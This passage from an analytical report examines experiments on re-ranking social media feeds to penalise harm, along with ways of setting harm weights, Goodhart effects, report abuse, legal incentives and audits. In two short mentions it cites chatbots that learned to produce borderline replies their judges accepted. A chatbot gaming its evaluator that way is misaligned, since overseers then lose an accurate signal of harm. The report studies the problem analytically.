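Across all five algorithms, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. On the 100-point scale, the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, although the change in this part of the index was not significant by itself. Stray and colleagues compare this narrowing with an average rise of 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades. Participants seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. Some people would not count the cooling as an improvement, since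 this measure would show no polarisation even if voters strongly disliked both parties, as long as they did so equally.

The decline in reported experience is statistically stronger than the decline in polarisation. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, and testing that many makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The p-value is about 0.002 for experience and about 0.02 for polarisation, so only the decline in experience would remain significant. Challenging Stereotypes and Add News account for most of that decline, and both added posts to the feed from accounts that users had not chosen to follow.

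Average wellbeing did not change detectably (95% interval −0.04 to +0.03 SD), so the algorithms together probably had no large effect in either direction. But the platforms' own tests show that ranking changes usually move wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD, and the interval includes most effects that small. The surveys also had few responses, with 5,700 people completing the one before the election and 3,739 the one before the inauguration. Stray and colleagues found no sign that any group was more likely than another to stop answering.

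### Did the feeds cost the platforms any time?

The reported changes are small in minutes partly because participants spent little time on these sites in their desktop browsers. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, about 7% of the average. Time on Reddit fell by about 11%, and time on X rose by about 11%. Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier feed need not conflict with a platform's business.

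Two details in their supplementary results weaken that conclusion. On every platform, the figures reported for all five algorithms combined are within 0.001 minutes a day of those for the two bridging algorithms alone. A simple average of the five separate results is −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. The headline figures may therefore mainly describe the two bridging algorithms, which started about a month before the others.

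The increase on X also depends on a small group. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had previously used X for more than five minutes a week, which removed about a tenth of the data, the increase disappeared. The fall in total time across the three platforms more than doubled and became statistically significant. The new feeds therefore reduced engagement somewhat for most participants. The large number of days in the study also helps narrow the margins of error for time, so lasting changes in the habits of a few heavy users could make these results look more certain than they are.

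### One objective with and without a harm term

The two bridging algorithms come close to a direct test of a harm term. Neither adds or removes posts, and both use the same six positive qualities with equal weight. The version with the harm term scores each post by

bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Bridging is the average of the six qualities. Persuasion covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Toxicity is the average of four classifier scores, for general toxicity, insults, threats and identity attacks. The positive and negative weights each add up to 1, so the harm weight λ is in effect 1. The experiment tested only this value.

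Suppose a post averages 0.50 on the six positive qualities but scores 0.8 for both general toxicity and insult. Each of those two scores has a weight of one-eighth, so the post loses 0.2 and ends with 0.30. It now ranks below a blander post with an average of 0.35 and no negative scores, which it would have outranked without the harm term.

The scores came from experimental classifiers in Perspective, a Google tool for rating comments. Its developers had trained the classifiers on human ratings of about 12,000 comments. Stray and colleagues dropped several classifiers before using the formula. The nuance classifier mostly measured comment length, and the profanity and flirtation classifiers flagged too many constructive posts. Both algorithms moved posts by about 30% of the batch on average, or 15 places in a batch of 50. But demoted posts stayed in the batch, so anyone who scrolled through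 all 50 still saw them.

Only the version with the harm term reduced polarisation significantly, by 0.042 SD compared with 0.015 SD for bridging alone. It also increased trust in other people by about 0.1 SD. These results do not establish that the harm term produced the gains, because a significant result for one algorithm and a non-significant result for the other do not show that the two differ. Stray and colleagues report that they could not distinguish them statistically. A rough calculation that allows for the shared control group gives a range of −0.07 to +0.01 SD for the difference in polarisation. If the true difference is 0.027 SD, a trial would need about 6,300 people for each algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting it, whereas this trial had about 1,360 for each.

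The harm term doesn't seem to have made the feed less attractive. Total time fell by 0.06 minutes a day with it and by 0.26 without it, and neither change was significant at the 5% level. Users also reported about the same experience with and without it.

Neither formula includes predicted engagement. The platforms used engagement to choose the 50 posts, but the extension then ordered them by bridging alone or by bridging minus harm. The comparison therefore shows what a harm term might add to an objective that already favours constructive posts. The same term could have a larger effect on a platform that ranks mostly by predicted clicks and replies, because such a platform shows more of the material that the term would demote.

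### Raising and lowering hostility on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a shorter experiment that tested more directly whether hostile political posts affect the people who read them. The researchers showed some users of X less of this content and others more. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, starting with a three-day baseline period with no changes. The 1,256 participants who finished all identified as Democrats or Republicans, and politics or social issues made up at least 5% of their feeds. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025.

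A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. About 11% of the posts in participants' feeds met this standard before the intervention.

In the reduced-exposure group, the extension pushed such posts far down the feed, and participants saw 91% fewer of them than their control group did. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team chose not to remove any posts because of concerns about censorship. In the increased-exposure group, the extension took hostile posts that matched the user's politics from other participants' feeds and inserted them into the user's feed. This group saw 23% more hostile posts than its control group did.

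| Outcome (100-point scales) | Less hostile content | More hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All of these results are significant, and the opposite changes in the two groups strengthen the evidence that the posts themselves had an effect. Most participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in emotions when participants looked back on the week in the final survey. A platform that relied on weekly surveys could therefore miss anger that its feed provokes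 every day.

The experiment is less useful for deciding how strong a penalty should be. A 91% cut in hostile posts and a 23% increase moved warmth by similar amounts, but the margins of error are about two points either way, nearly as large as the effects, so the similarity may be a coincidence. It is therefore only weak evidence that adding a few hostile posts matters more than removing many.

Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant effect on engagement, and they suggest that any effect would be small, but their figures are consistent with a larger one. In the reduced-exposure experiment, people liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, compared with 5.0% in the control group (16% lower), and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74% (38% lower). Both rates rose when people saw more hostile posts. These differences could be due to chance, but a company would want a larger trial before assuming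 that demoting such posts would not reduce engagement.

### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* reports an experiment in which an extension hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and the content they wrote became less toxic. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not find the same drop in engagement, possibly because its harm term only moved toxic posts down the batch.

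*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) analysed 100,000 users in each of two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. It found no drawbacks to filtering and no change in what people wrote. Nextdoor ran the filters on the platform itself, so the trials did not depend on volunteers with a browser extension. In 2022 the company hid offensive comments after at least one member had reported them and a model had predicted that moderators would probably remove them. Many people had already read the comments by then, and views of offensive comments fell by only 12%.

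The later trial, which began in November 2023, scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as people wrote them and hid those above a threshold from the feed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but Grüning and Katsaros found no significant effect on how often people visited, how much they read or how much they posted, including how many offensive posts they wrote.

Part of the explanation may be that Nextdoor users saw little offensive content. In the 2022 trial, the control group viewed about two offensive comments in a month, out of about 360 comments. Removing nearly all of these changes a feed much less than removing most of the hostile political posts from X. The trials could also have missed small changes. They could reliably detect effects of 0.02 SD, which was about 3% of average visits in the 2022 trial because people vary so much in how often they visit. By comparison,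 Facebook's removal of its quality terms initially changed impressions by only 0.4%. Neither Nextdoor trial reported a measure of wellbeing, so people may have felt better without behaving differently.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a cruder change, which replaced some users' personalised feeds with randomly chosen posts for a month. Users saw fewer toxic posts on average, but those who had previously seen the fewest saw about 13 a month instead of 10, because personalisation had been limiting their exposure. A harm term that demoted toxic posts for everyone would avoid this problem. The random feed also reduced use, which cost the platform one rupee of advertising revenue for every 2.5 toxic posts that the average user no longer saw.

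### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also tested ranking by survey answers in their 2025 audit of Twitter. They asked users about individual tweets from their own feeds, then worked out which tweets would have ranked highest by those stated preferences. These tweets contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards the other side.

Ranking by stated preferences might also reinforce echo chambers, because people tend to say they want posts from those who share their politics. A term based on these answers could reduce hostility partly by hiding all posts from the other side, including those from its polite members. Bridging algorithms are meant to avoid this by favouring posts that both sides might appreciate. Nobody in the audit used the re-ranked feed for any length of time, so the audit shows which tweets the objective would select, but not how users would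 feel or behave after months of seeing them.

### Why the 2020 election studies found no effect on attitudes

Before these experiments, the best-known evidence suggested that changing a feed does little to political attitudes. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and other academics worked with Meta to alter people's feeds on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In separate experiments, they switched users to a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, and showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

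The changes were large, but they did not directly target hostility. A chronological feed can contain as many insults as a ranked one, and a post from a like-minded friend may not be hostile at all. Piccardi and colleagues argue that interventions like these have more diffuse effects, whereas a language model can now pick out the posts most likely to increase hostility. This explanation fits a 2026 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, cited by Stray and colleagues, in which switching users between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds did not change affective polarisation either.

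The difference might also come from the platform. Piccardi's experiment was on X, and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge polarisation fell by only 0.015 SD, which was not significant, among people who had not been using X at all. But when Stray and colleagues excluded only the more regular X users, the fall remained at 0.027 SD, so their data don't settle the question.

Even the positive results are small. A fall of 0.027 SD would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 49th. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform made the change for everyone, because the change would apply on phones too and give writers a reason to be more constructive. That is plausible, though writers might learn to phrase the same hostility in ways the classifiers miss.

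### From a re-ranked feed to a trained system

The simulations described earlier assumed that what people see changes them. These experiments support that assumption for feelings towards opponents, which became slightly warmer after a week with fewer hostile posts. They offer less support for the idea that people's tastes in content quickly follow their feed. In the random-feed experiment, users saw fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer, but they shared a higher proportion of the toxic posts they did see. This suggests that many of them still wanted such posts after a month. In the theory of drifting tastes, that would mean that people's tastes move only weakly towards what they consume or are pulled strongly back to where they began. Either would reduce the long-term benefit of steering users away from harmful material.

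A trained system could also behave differently from the two bridging algorithms, which used fixed weights. Nobody trained a model to maximise their scores. A recommender trained on engagement minus harm could search the whole inventory for engaging, low-harm posts, and might find some that an extension never receives. It could also learn to exploit errors in the harm measure, as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned to produce borderline replies that their judges accepted. Re-ordering 50 posts gives a system little opportunity to do either.

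Researchers could use a browser extension to partly test whether penalising harm changes what a ranker learns. Over six months, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge recorded 196 million posts and comments that participants saw and 84 million of their reactions. With data on that scale, a team could train two rankers, one with a harm term in its reward and one without, and randomly assign volunteers to them. But the data would mostly cover posts the platforms had selected for engagement, so neither ranker could learn much about the posts the platforms left out.

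## Setting the weight, and the costs of optimising a wellbeing measure

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested only one harm weight. A platform that adopts a harm term must choose its weight, λ, and keep it suitable as posts, users and models change. It can set λ directly, or set a cap on harm and calculate the λ needed to meet it. Alternatively, it can leave the ranking formula as it is and reject changes to the system that increase harm.

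### A price, a cap or a launch check

A fixed λ sets how much engagement the system will give up to avoid a given amount of harm. Basing it on evidence means estimating how much harm comes with each unit of engagement and deciding how bad that harm is. Liu and others (2022), cited in After Babel, found that each additional daily hour on social media was associated with 13% higher odds of depressive symptoms among adolescents. If 20% of teenagers had such symptoms, 13% higher odds would raise the figure to about 22%, or one more case for every 49 teenagers who added an hour a day. Those 49 would spend about 18,000 extra hours online in a year. A company that valued avoiding one case at $10,000 would then subtract about 56 cents from the value of each extra hour.

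However, the finding is an association, and if only a tenth of it were causal, the price would be under 6 cents. Experiments can't determine the $10,000 figure, because it is a moral judgement.

With a constraint, the company instead sets a cap of x harmful exposures, which engineers can turn back into a penalty. If E is engagement and H is the number of harmful exposures, the system maximises

E − λ(H − x)

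and λ adjusts itself. Each day it rises a little if exposures were above the cap and falls a little if they were below, but never goes below zero. If the platform would stay under the cap anyway, λ settles at zero and the harm term disappears. Otherwise λ settles at the engagement the platform would gain from one more permitted exposure, which economists call the shadow price of the cap.

A penalty and a cap can therefore produce the same feed on an ordinary day but different feeds when conditions change. Suppose a platform has 1,000 harmful exposures a day and can avoid any of them by showing something else. Doing so loses 0.2 clicks each for 400 of them, 1 click each for another 300, 5 clicks each for 200 and 40 clicks each for the last 100. A weight of λ = 2 avoids the first 700 and leaves 300, as does a cap of 300.

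| Situation | Fixed λ = 2: exposures | Fixed λ = 2: clicks lost | Cap of 300: exposures | Cap of 300: clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 300 | 380 | 300 | 380 |
| Twice as many harmful posts | 600 | 760 | 300 | 2,260 |
| Harmful posts three times as engaging | 600 | 240 | 300 | 1,140 |

When harmful posts double, users see more of them under the fixed weight, whereas under the cap the platform loses engagement. In the last row, harmful posts have become more gripping, so the same fixed weight protects fewer people. The cap also harms authors, because as λ rises to meet it, the system demotes posts that a classifier rates as only slightly likely to be harmful, many of which are harmless.

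A launch check also implies a λ, though nobody writes it down. Staff who approve a change that adds 10,000 clicks and 20 reports value an avoided report at less than 500 clicks. Teams can apply different rates without noticing. If one team accepts an extra report to gain 160 clicks, and another gives up 400 clicks to avoid one, the company loses 240 clicks and the number of reports stays the same.

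If a rule blocks a launch only when a test finds a statistically significant rise in harm, users suffer when measurement is noisy, because a small experiment will miss a small rise. If each of 40 launches in a year raised harm by an undetected 0.5%, harm would end the year 22% higher. Requiring evidence that harm did not rise by more than a set margin shifts the burden to the platform, which then has to run larger tests or give up some good changes.

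### Why severe harms call for a cap

A small weight removes the harmful exposures whose removal reduces engagement least, and those may not be the ones that matter most. Suppose a video about self-harm has a 10% chance of harming either of two users. The first user has a 0.25 chance of clicking it and the second has a 0.60 chance, while each has a 0.20 chance of clicking the next-best video. The system withholds the self-harm video from the first user if λ is above 0.5, but from the second only if λ is above 4. At λ = 2, it still shows the video to the second user, who may be looking for it in a crisis, and withholds it only from the first, who had little interest in it.

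A cap on total exposures has the same fault, since the system loses the least engagement by protecting people like the first user. A cap for each user works better. It gives each person a separate λ, which rises as high as needed for the people most drawn to the material. For content such as instructions for suicide, the sensible cap is zero, which amounts to a filter. For common and mild harms, a fixed penalty per exposure is more reasonable, because few people would want a platform to give up 40 clicks to spare someone one irritating post. A fixed penalty also rewards every further reduction, whereas a platform that has met its cap gains nothing by going lower.

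In August 2026 Meta accepted a per-user cap on time when it settled claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, which it denies. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either, according to Texas Public Radio's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The limit doesn't depend on what a teenager is doing, so someone chatting happily with friends loses as much time as someone who can't stop scrolling.

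Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in the case, signed the agreement the same day, as PPC Land (2026) reports. But she asked how the restrictions would work for teenagers whose parents were unwilling or unable to monitor their accounts, according to the Daily Journal.

A cap on one platform can also send users to its rivals. To allow for this, the settlement lowers the two-hour limit to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps. Meta said about $5.3 billion of its payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar features and paying the same amount between them, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers doubted this would happen, since those companies are not parties to the case.

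### When the measure becomes the target

Every method so far relies on a measure of harm, and measures tend to get worse when people or systems optimise them. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 harmful posts and a classifier recognises 800 of them. A penalty removes 90% of those 800, leaving 80 of them and the 200 the classifier missed. Measured harm has fallen by 90% and real harm by 72%. Now suppose users reword and repost half of the removed posts so that the classifier misses them. The feed then contains 640 harmful posts, so real harm is down by only 36%, while measured harm is still down by 90%. The classifier now recognises one in eight harmful posts, down from four in five.

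The chatbots that learned to write borderline replies drifted in this way even though no human authors were involved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes how harms that the objective leaves out altogether get worse, and drift within a measure adds to that damage.

Counting a company's safety tools can also be a misleading measure of its safety work, because the count includes tools that few people use or that don't work. Instagram publicly promoted a feature called "Take a Break", but 1.8% of teens used it, according to an internal document reported in National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*. Duffy (2026) reports in *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* that researchers at New York University and Northeastern University found that 66% of Instagram's youth safety tools either did not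 work or were too hard for a young person to find.

Defenders of harm terms can reply that engagement is a proxy too, and that platforms have optimised it for far longer. Clicks became a worse guide to interest once creators learned to write misleading headlines. Leaving out the harm term doesn't avoid Goodhart's law, because the system then maximises a different flawed measure. In the example, real harm still fell by more than a third. Goodhart's law is a reason to relabel data often, to keep a second measure that the system never optimises, and to keep the weight moderate, since a heavier penalty gives creators more to gain from evading the classifier.

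### Reports as a weapon

When a harm term uses reports or blocks, people have a reason to report or block for purposes other than flagging harm. A 2019 study by Burrell, Kahn and others, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that some Twitter users reported tweets and accounts to benefit themselves or a cause.

Suppose ten people report a post in good faith, and 200 opponents then report it too. A platform could count at most 20 reports per post, so the opponents would add only ten to the count. But the cap would also treat a post that distressed thousands of people as if it had distressed 20. The platform could instead normalise the reports, for instance by dividing each one by the number of reports the person who filed it made that week. If each opponent files 50 reports a week and each honest user files one, the opponents' 200 reports count as 4 and the ten honest reports still count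 as 10.

Normalising also reduces the weight of truthful reports from people who receive a lot of abuse. If a woman reports all 50 abusive comments she receives in a week, each report counts for one-fiftieth, just as it would for a member of the organised group. Trust scores can avoid this if they depend on whether moderators agreed with a person's earlier reports, because a truthful user then keeps her full weight however often she reports. Platforms can use these scores to decide whether to demote a post at once or send it to a human reviewer. LinkedIn disclosed in 2023 that it uses reports to order the queue for human review, so a false report there may waste a moderator's time without necessarily demoting the post.

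Predicting reports separately for each viewer, as X does, also limits the damage, because a group can then affect strangers' feeds only by distorting the model's training data. That is harder than mass-reporting one post.

### Knowing who is vulnerable

The same post can be harmless to most people and dangerous to a few, so a platform might want a different λ for each user. RankAid, the system proposed in *First, do no harm*, relies on another system to infer each user's vulnerability, for example by analysing language. *First, do no harm* cites research that assesses people's mental state from their posts or search histories. It tests RankAid on film ratings because, for privacy reasons, no public dataset combines viewing histories with clinical diagnoses.

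An inferred diagnosis would often be wrong, just as most posts flagged for a rare harm can be harmless. If 1% of a million users were in crisis, and a detector found 80% of them but also flagged 5% of everyone else, it would flag 8,000 people in crisis and 49,500 others. The company would hold records wrongly suggesting that those 49,500 people were suicidal. Those records could leak, or an advertiser or insurer might want them.

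A platform can avoid inferring who is vulnerable by applying the penalty to everyone. Setting every RankAid user's vulnerability to 0.56, which was enough to clear harmful films from the top ten, would require no knowledge of anybody's mental state, but ranking accuracy would be 26% lower for all of them. Much smaller weights might be enough, since the designers found that even a tiny penalty and reward suppressed risky films in their test. A platform could also limit how many videos on, say, extreme dieting any account gets in a day. This requires only a count of what it has shown, which it already has.

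Protecting children raises a similar problem, because a platform must first work out who is a child. Stocktonia's article on the Meta settlement reports that privacy experts have cautioned against stronger age verification. According to ComplexDiscovery, the settlement lets Meta keep age-check data only until it has established a user's age status, with some exceptions. Meta committed to building a model that detects users under 13, and in return the attorneys general gave up specified children's-privacy claims over the data needed for the model.

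### Penalising what people choose

A harm term lowers the rank of items that people would otherwise click, so some may call it paternalistic. Meta has resisted limits of this kind. In November 2025 it asked a federal court to block California's restrictions on personalised feeds (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025). When critics complained in 2026 that young people could easily dismiss Instagram's time reminders, Meta replied that this was intentional because the feature let young people decide for themselves how long to stay.

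The best reply is that what people click on often conflicts with what they would prefer on reflection. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. Meta's internal research described teenagers giving "an addict's narrative" about Instagram, in which they wished to spend less time on it but could not stop, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*. A penalty based on users' own later judgements gives those judgements more influence over the feed, without requiring the company to decide what is good for them. The objection is also much weaker when the content harms someone else, because demoting harassment can be justified without appealing to what the user would prefer on reflection.

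A platform could also apply a harm weight by default and let adults reduce it. In practice, nearly everyone would keep the default. According to internal Meta documents from 2022, young users rarely change their settings and describe changing notification settings as "overwhelming". Research from the same year found that only between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of its algorithmic feed.

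So the company sets the weight for most people either way, even when the default is λ = 0. The settlement gives Meta's under-18 users the option of a feed without personalisation, and one critic quoted by Stocktonia wants that feed to be the default for teens. To get better evidence of what people prefer on reflection, a platform could give them each version for a month and ask which they would keep.

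### When one harm falls and another rises

A feed without personalisation may reduce compulsive use but still do harm in other ways. When Guess and colleagues switched people to a mostly chronological feed around the 2020 election, average time spent over three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. If views fell in proportion to time spent, people saw about 36% more untrustworthy material in total on Facebook and 8% more on Instagram.

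This probably happened because, as with Twitter's chronological feed, people lost the quality terms along with the engagement predictions. A non-personalised feed that kept its quality terms might avoid the problem. Other conflicts are harder to remove by design. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for example, polarisation fell but users' reported experience got worse.

A platform that penalises several harms needs a weight for each, and the ratio between the weights matters as much as their size. Suppose a change prevents ten late-night sessions but causes three extra views of false news. The change is worth making only if the weight on a late-night session is more than 0.3 times the weight on a view of false news. If the platform instead sets a separate cap on each harm, it doesn't have to state this ratio, but it may be impossible to meet all the caps at once, and someone then has to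 decide which to relax.

### The incentive not to measure

A company that measures harm also creates a record that it knew about the harm. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing their platforms and had failed to warn users adequately. It awarded $6 million to a young woman identified as K.G.M. and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. A judge has since refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, and Meta has appealed.

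Hindustan Times writes that the jury relied heavily on internal documents and research, including a 2019 presentation with the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The newspaper links Meta's 70% share to the fact that most of the internal documents shown at trial came from Meta. Jurors may have had other reasons for the split, but company lawyers could easily conclude that Meta paid more because it had more research on file.

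In the states' case against Meta, Arturo Béjar testified that internal research found young users having harmful experiences at rates well above those the company disclosed. The states accused Meta of knowing about risks and hiding them. A company that measured harm, published the results and acted on them would be in a much better position than one accused of hiding them. Whether it would be better off than a company that never measured harm depends on the costs. The figures below are invented, for a company that might lose a $1 billion lawsuit.

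| Company's choice | Chance of losing | Expected damages | Lost revenue | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not measure harm | 5% | $50m | 0 | $50m |
| Measures harm and ignores it | 15% | $150m | 0 | $150m |
| Measures harm and acts on it | 2% | $20m | $40m | $60m |

Not measuring is the cheapest option, and acting on the findings costs far less than ignoring them. If the law added an expected penalty of $20 million for not measuring, that option would cost $70 million, and acting on the findings would become the cheapest.

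The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes a duty of this kind. Article 34 requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, including their recommender systems, at least once a year. These risks include serious negative effects on people's physical and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires the platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing their recommender systems. The maximum fine for a breach is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would be more than $12 billion, according to Duffy.

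Under these articles, ignoring a measure can count against a company. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act, preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded indicators of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, according to a text republished by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. In July the Commission made a similar finding about night-time use of Facebook and Instagram. It also suggested, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*, that Meta make its recommendation systems less focused on engagement, which comes close to asking for a different objective.

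On 6 November the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main feed can lead people into "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the findings cover both the company's risk assessment and its countermeasures. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". Meta disputes the July findings, and none of these cases has reached a final decision.

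The duty does not remove the incentive entirely. The European Commission drew on TikTok's internal data and documents for its February finding, so a company's own measurements can still be used against it in Europe. A company might therefore fulfil the duty with measures that are unlikely to reveal much. The Commission has made that a little harder by naming night-time use and how often users open the app.

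### Auditing a measure instead of training on it

Some proposals would keep harm measures out of the objective and leave them to independent auditors. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Under the US settlement, an auditor will review Meta's compliance and report to a committee of state attorneys general, with public summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The auditor will also assess how well the safety features work. The independent survey planned by Haidt, Hancock and Lim would similarly let outsiders compare platforms.

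An audit is useful because no part of the system has been trained to score well on it. In the classifier example, harm fell by 90% as measured by the target. An auditor who had people read a random sample of posts would have found a 36% fall, and the gap would have revealed the drift. A user-level survey works well as an audit because an audit doesn't need to identify which post caused the harm.

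An audit changes nothing in the feed until somebody acts on it, and a harmful pattern may last a year before the next report, whereas a harm term affects every ranking. Companies also optimise for the results of an audit that determines bonuses or fines, though more slowly than a recommender optimises its objective.

Launch checks can make a measure less reliable in the same way. Suppose 40 changes have no real effect on harm, but random error makes their measured effects vary by about 0.5%. If staff approve the 20 that look best, their measured improvements will average about 0.4%, or roughly 8% in total, with no change in real harm. Comparison with a holdout that received none of the changes would correct the mistake.

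The two uses can be combined if they rely on different measures. A platform could rank by classifiers and predicted survey answers, while an outside body asks a random sample of users about harassment, sleep and regretted use, and changes some of the questions each year. The platform would see the overall results but not the individual answers, so it could not train a model on those answers.

Access then becomes the main difficulty. The settlement lets Meta's auditor see only relevant material that is not legally privileged, which gives the company a reason to run its most sensitive research through its lawyers. The settlement also leaves individuals and school districts free to sue, and they could try to use the auditor's public summaries as evidence. The auditor will serve for five years, according to Fortune (2026), while most of Meta's obligations last for ten.
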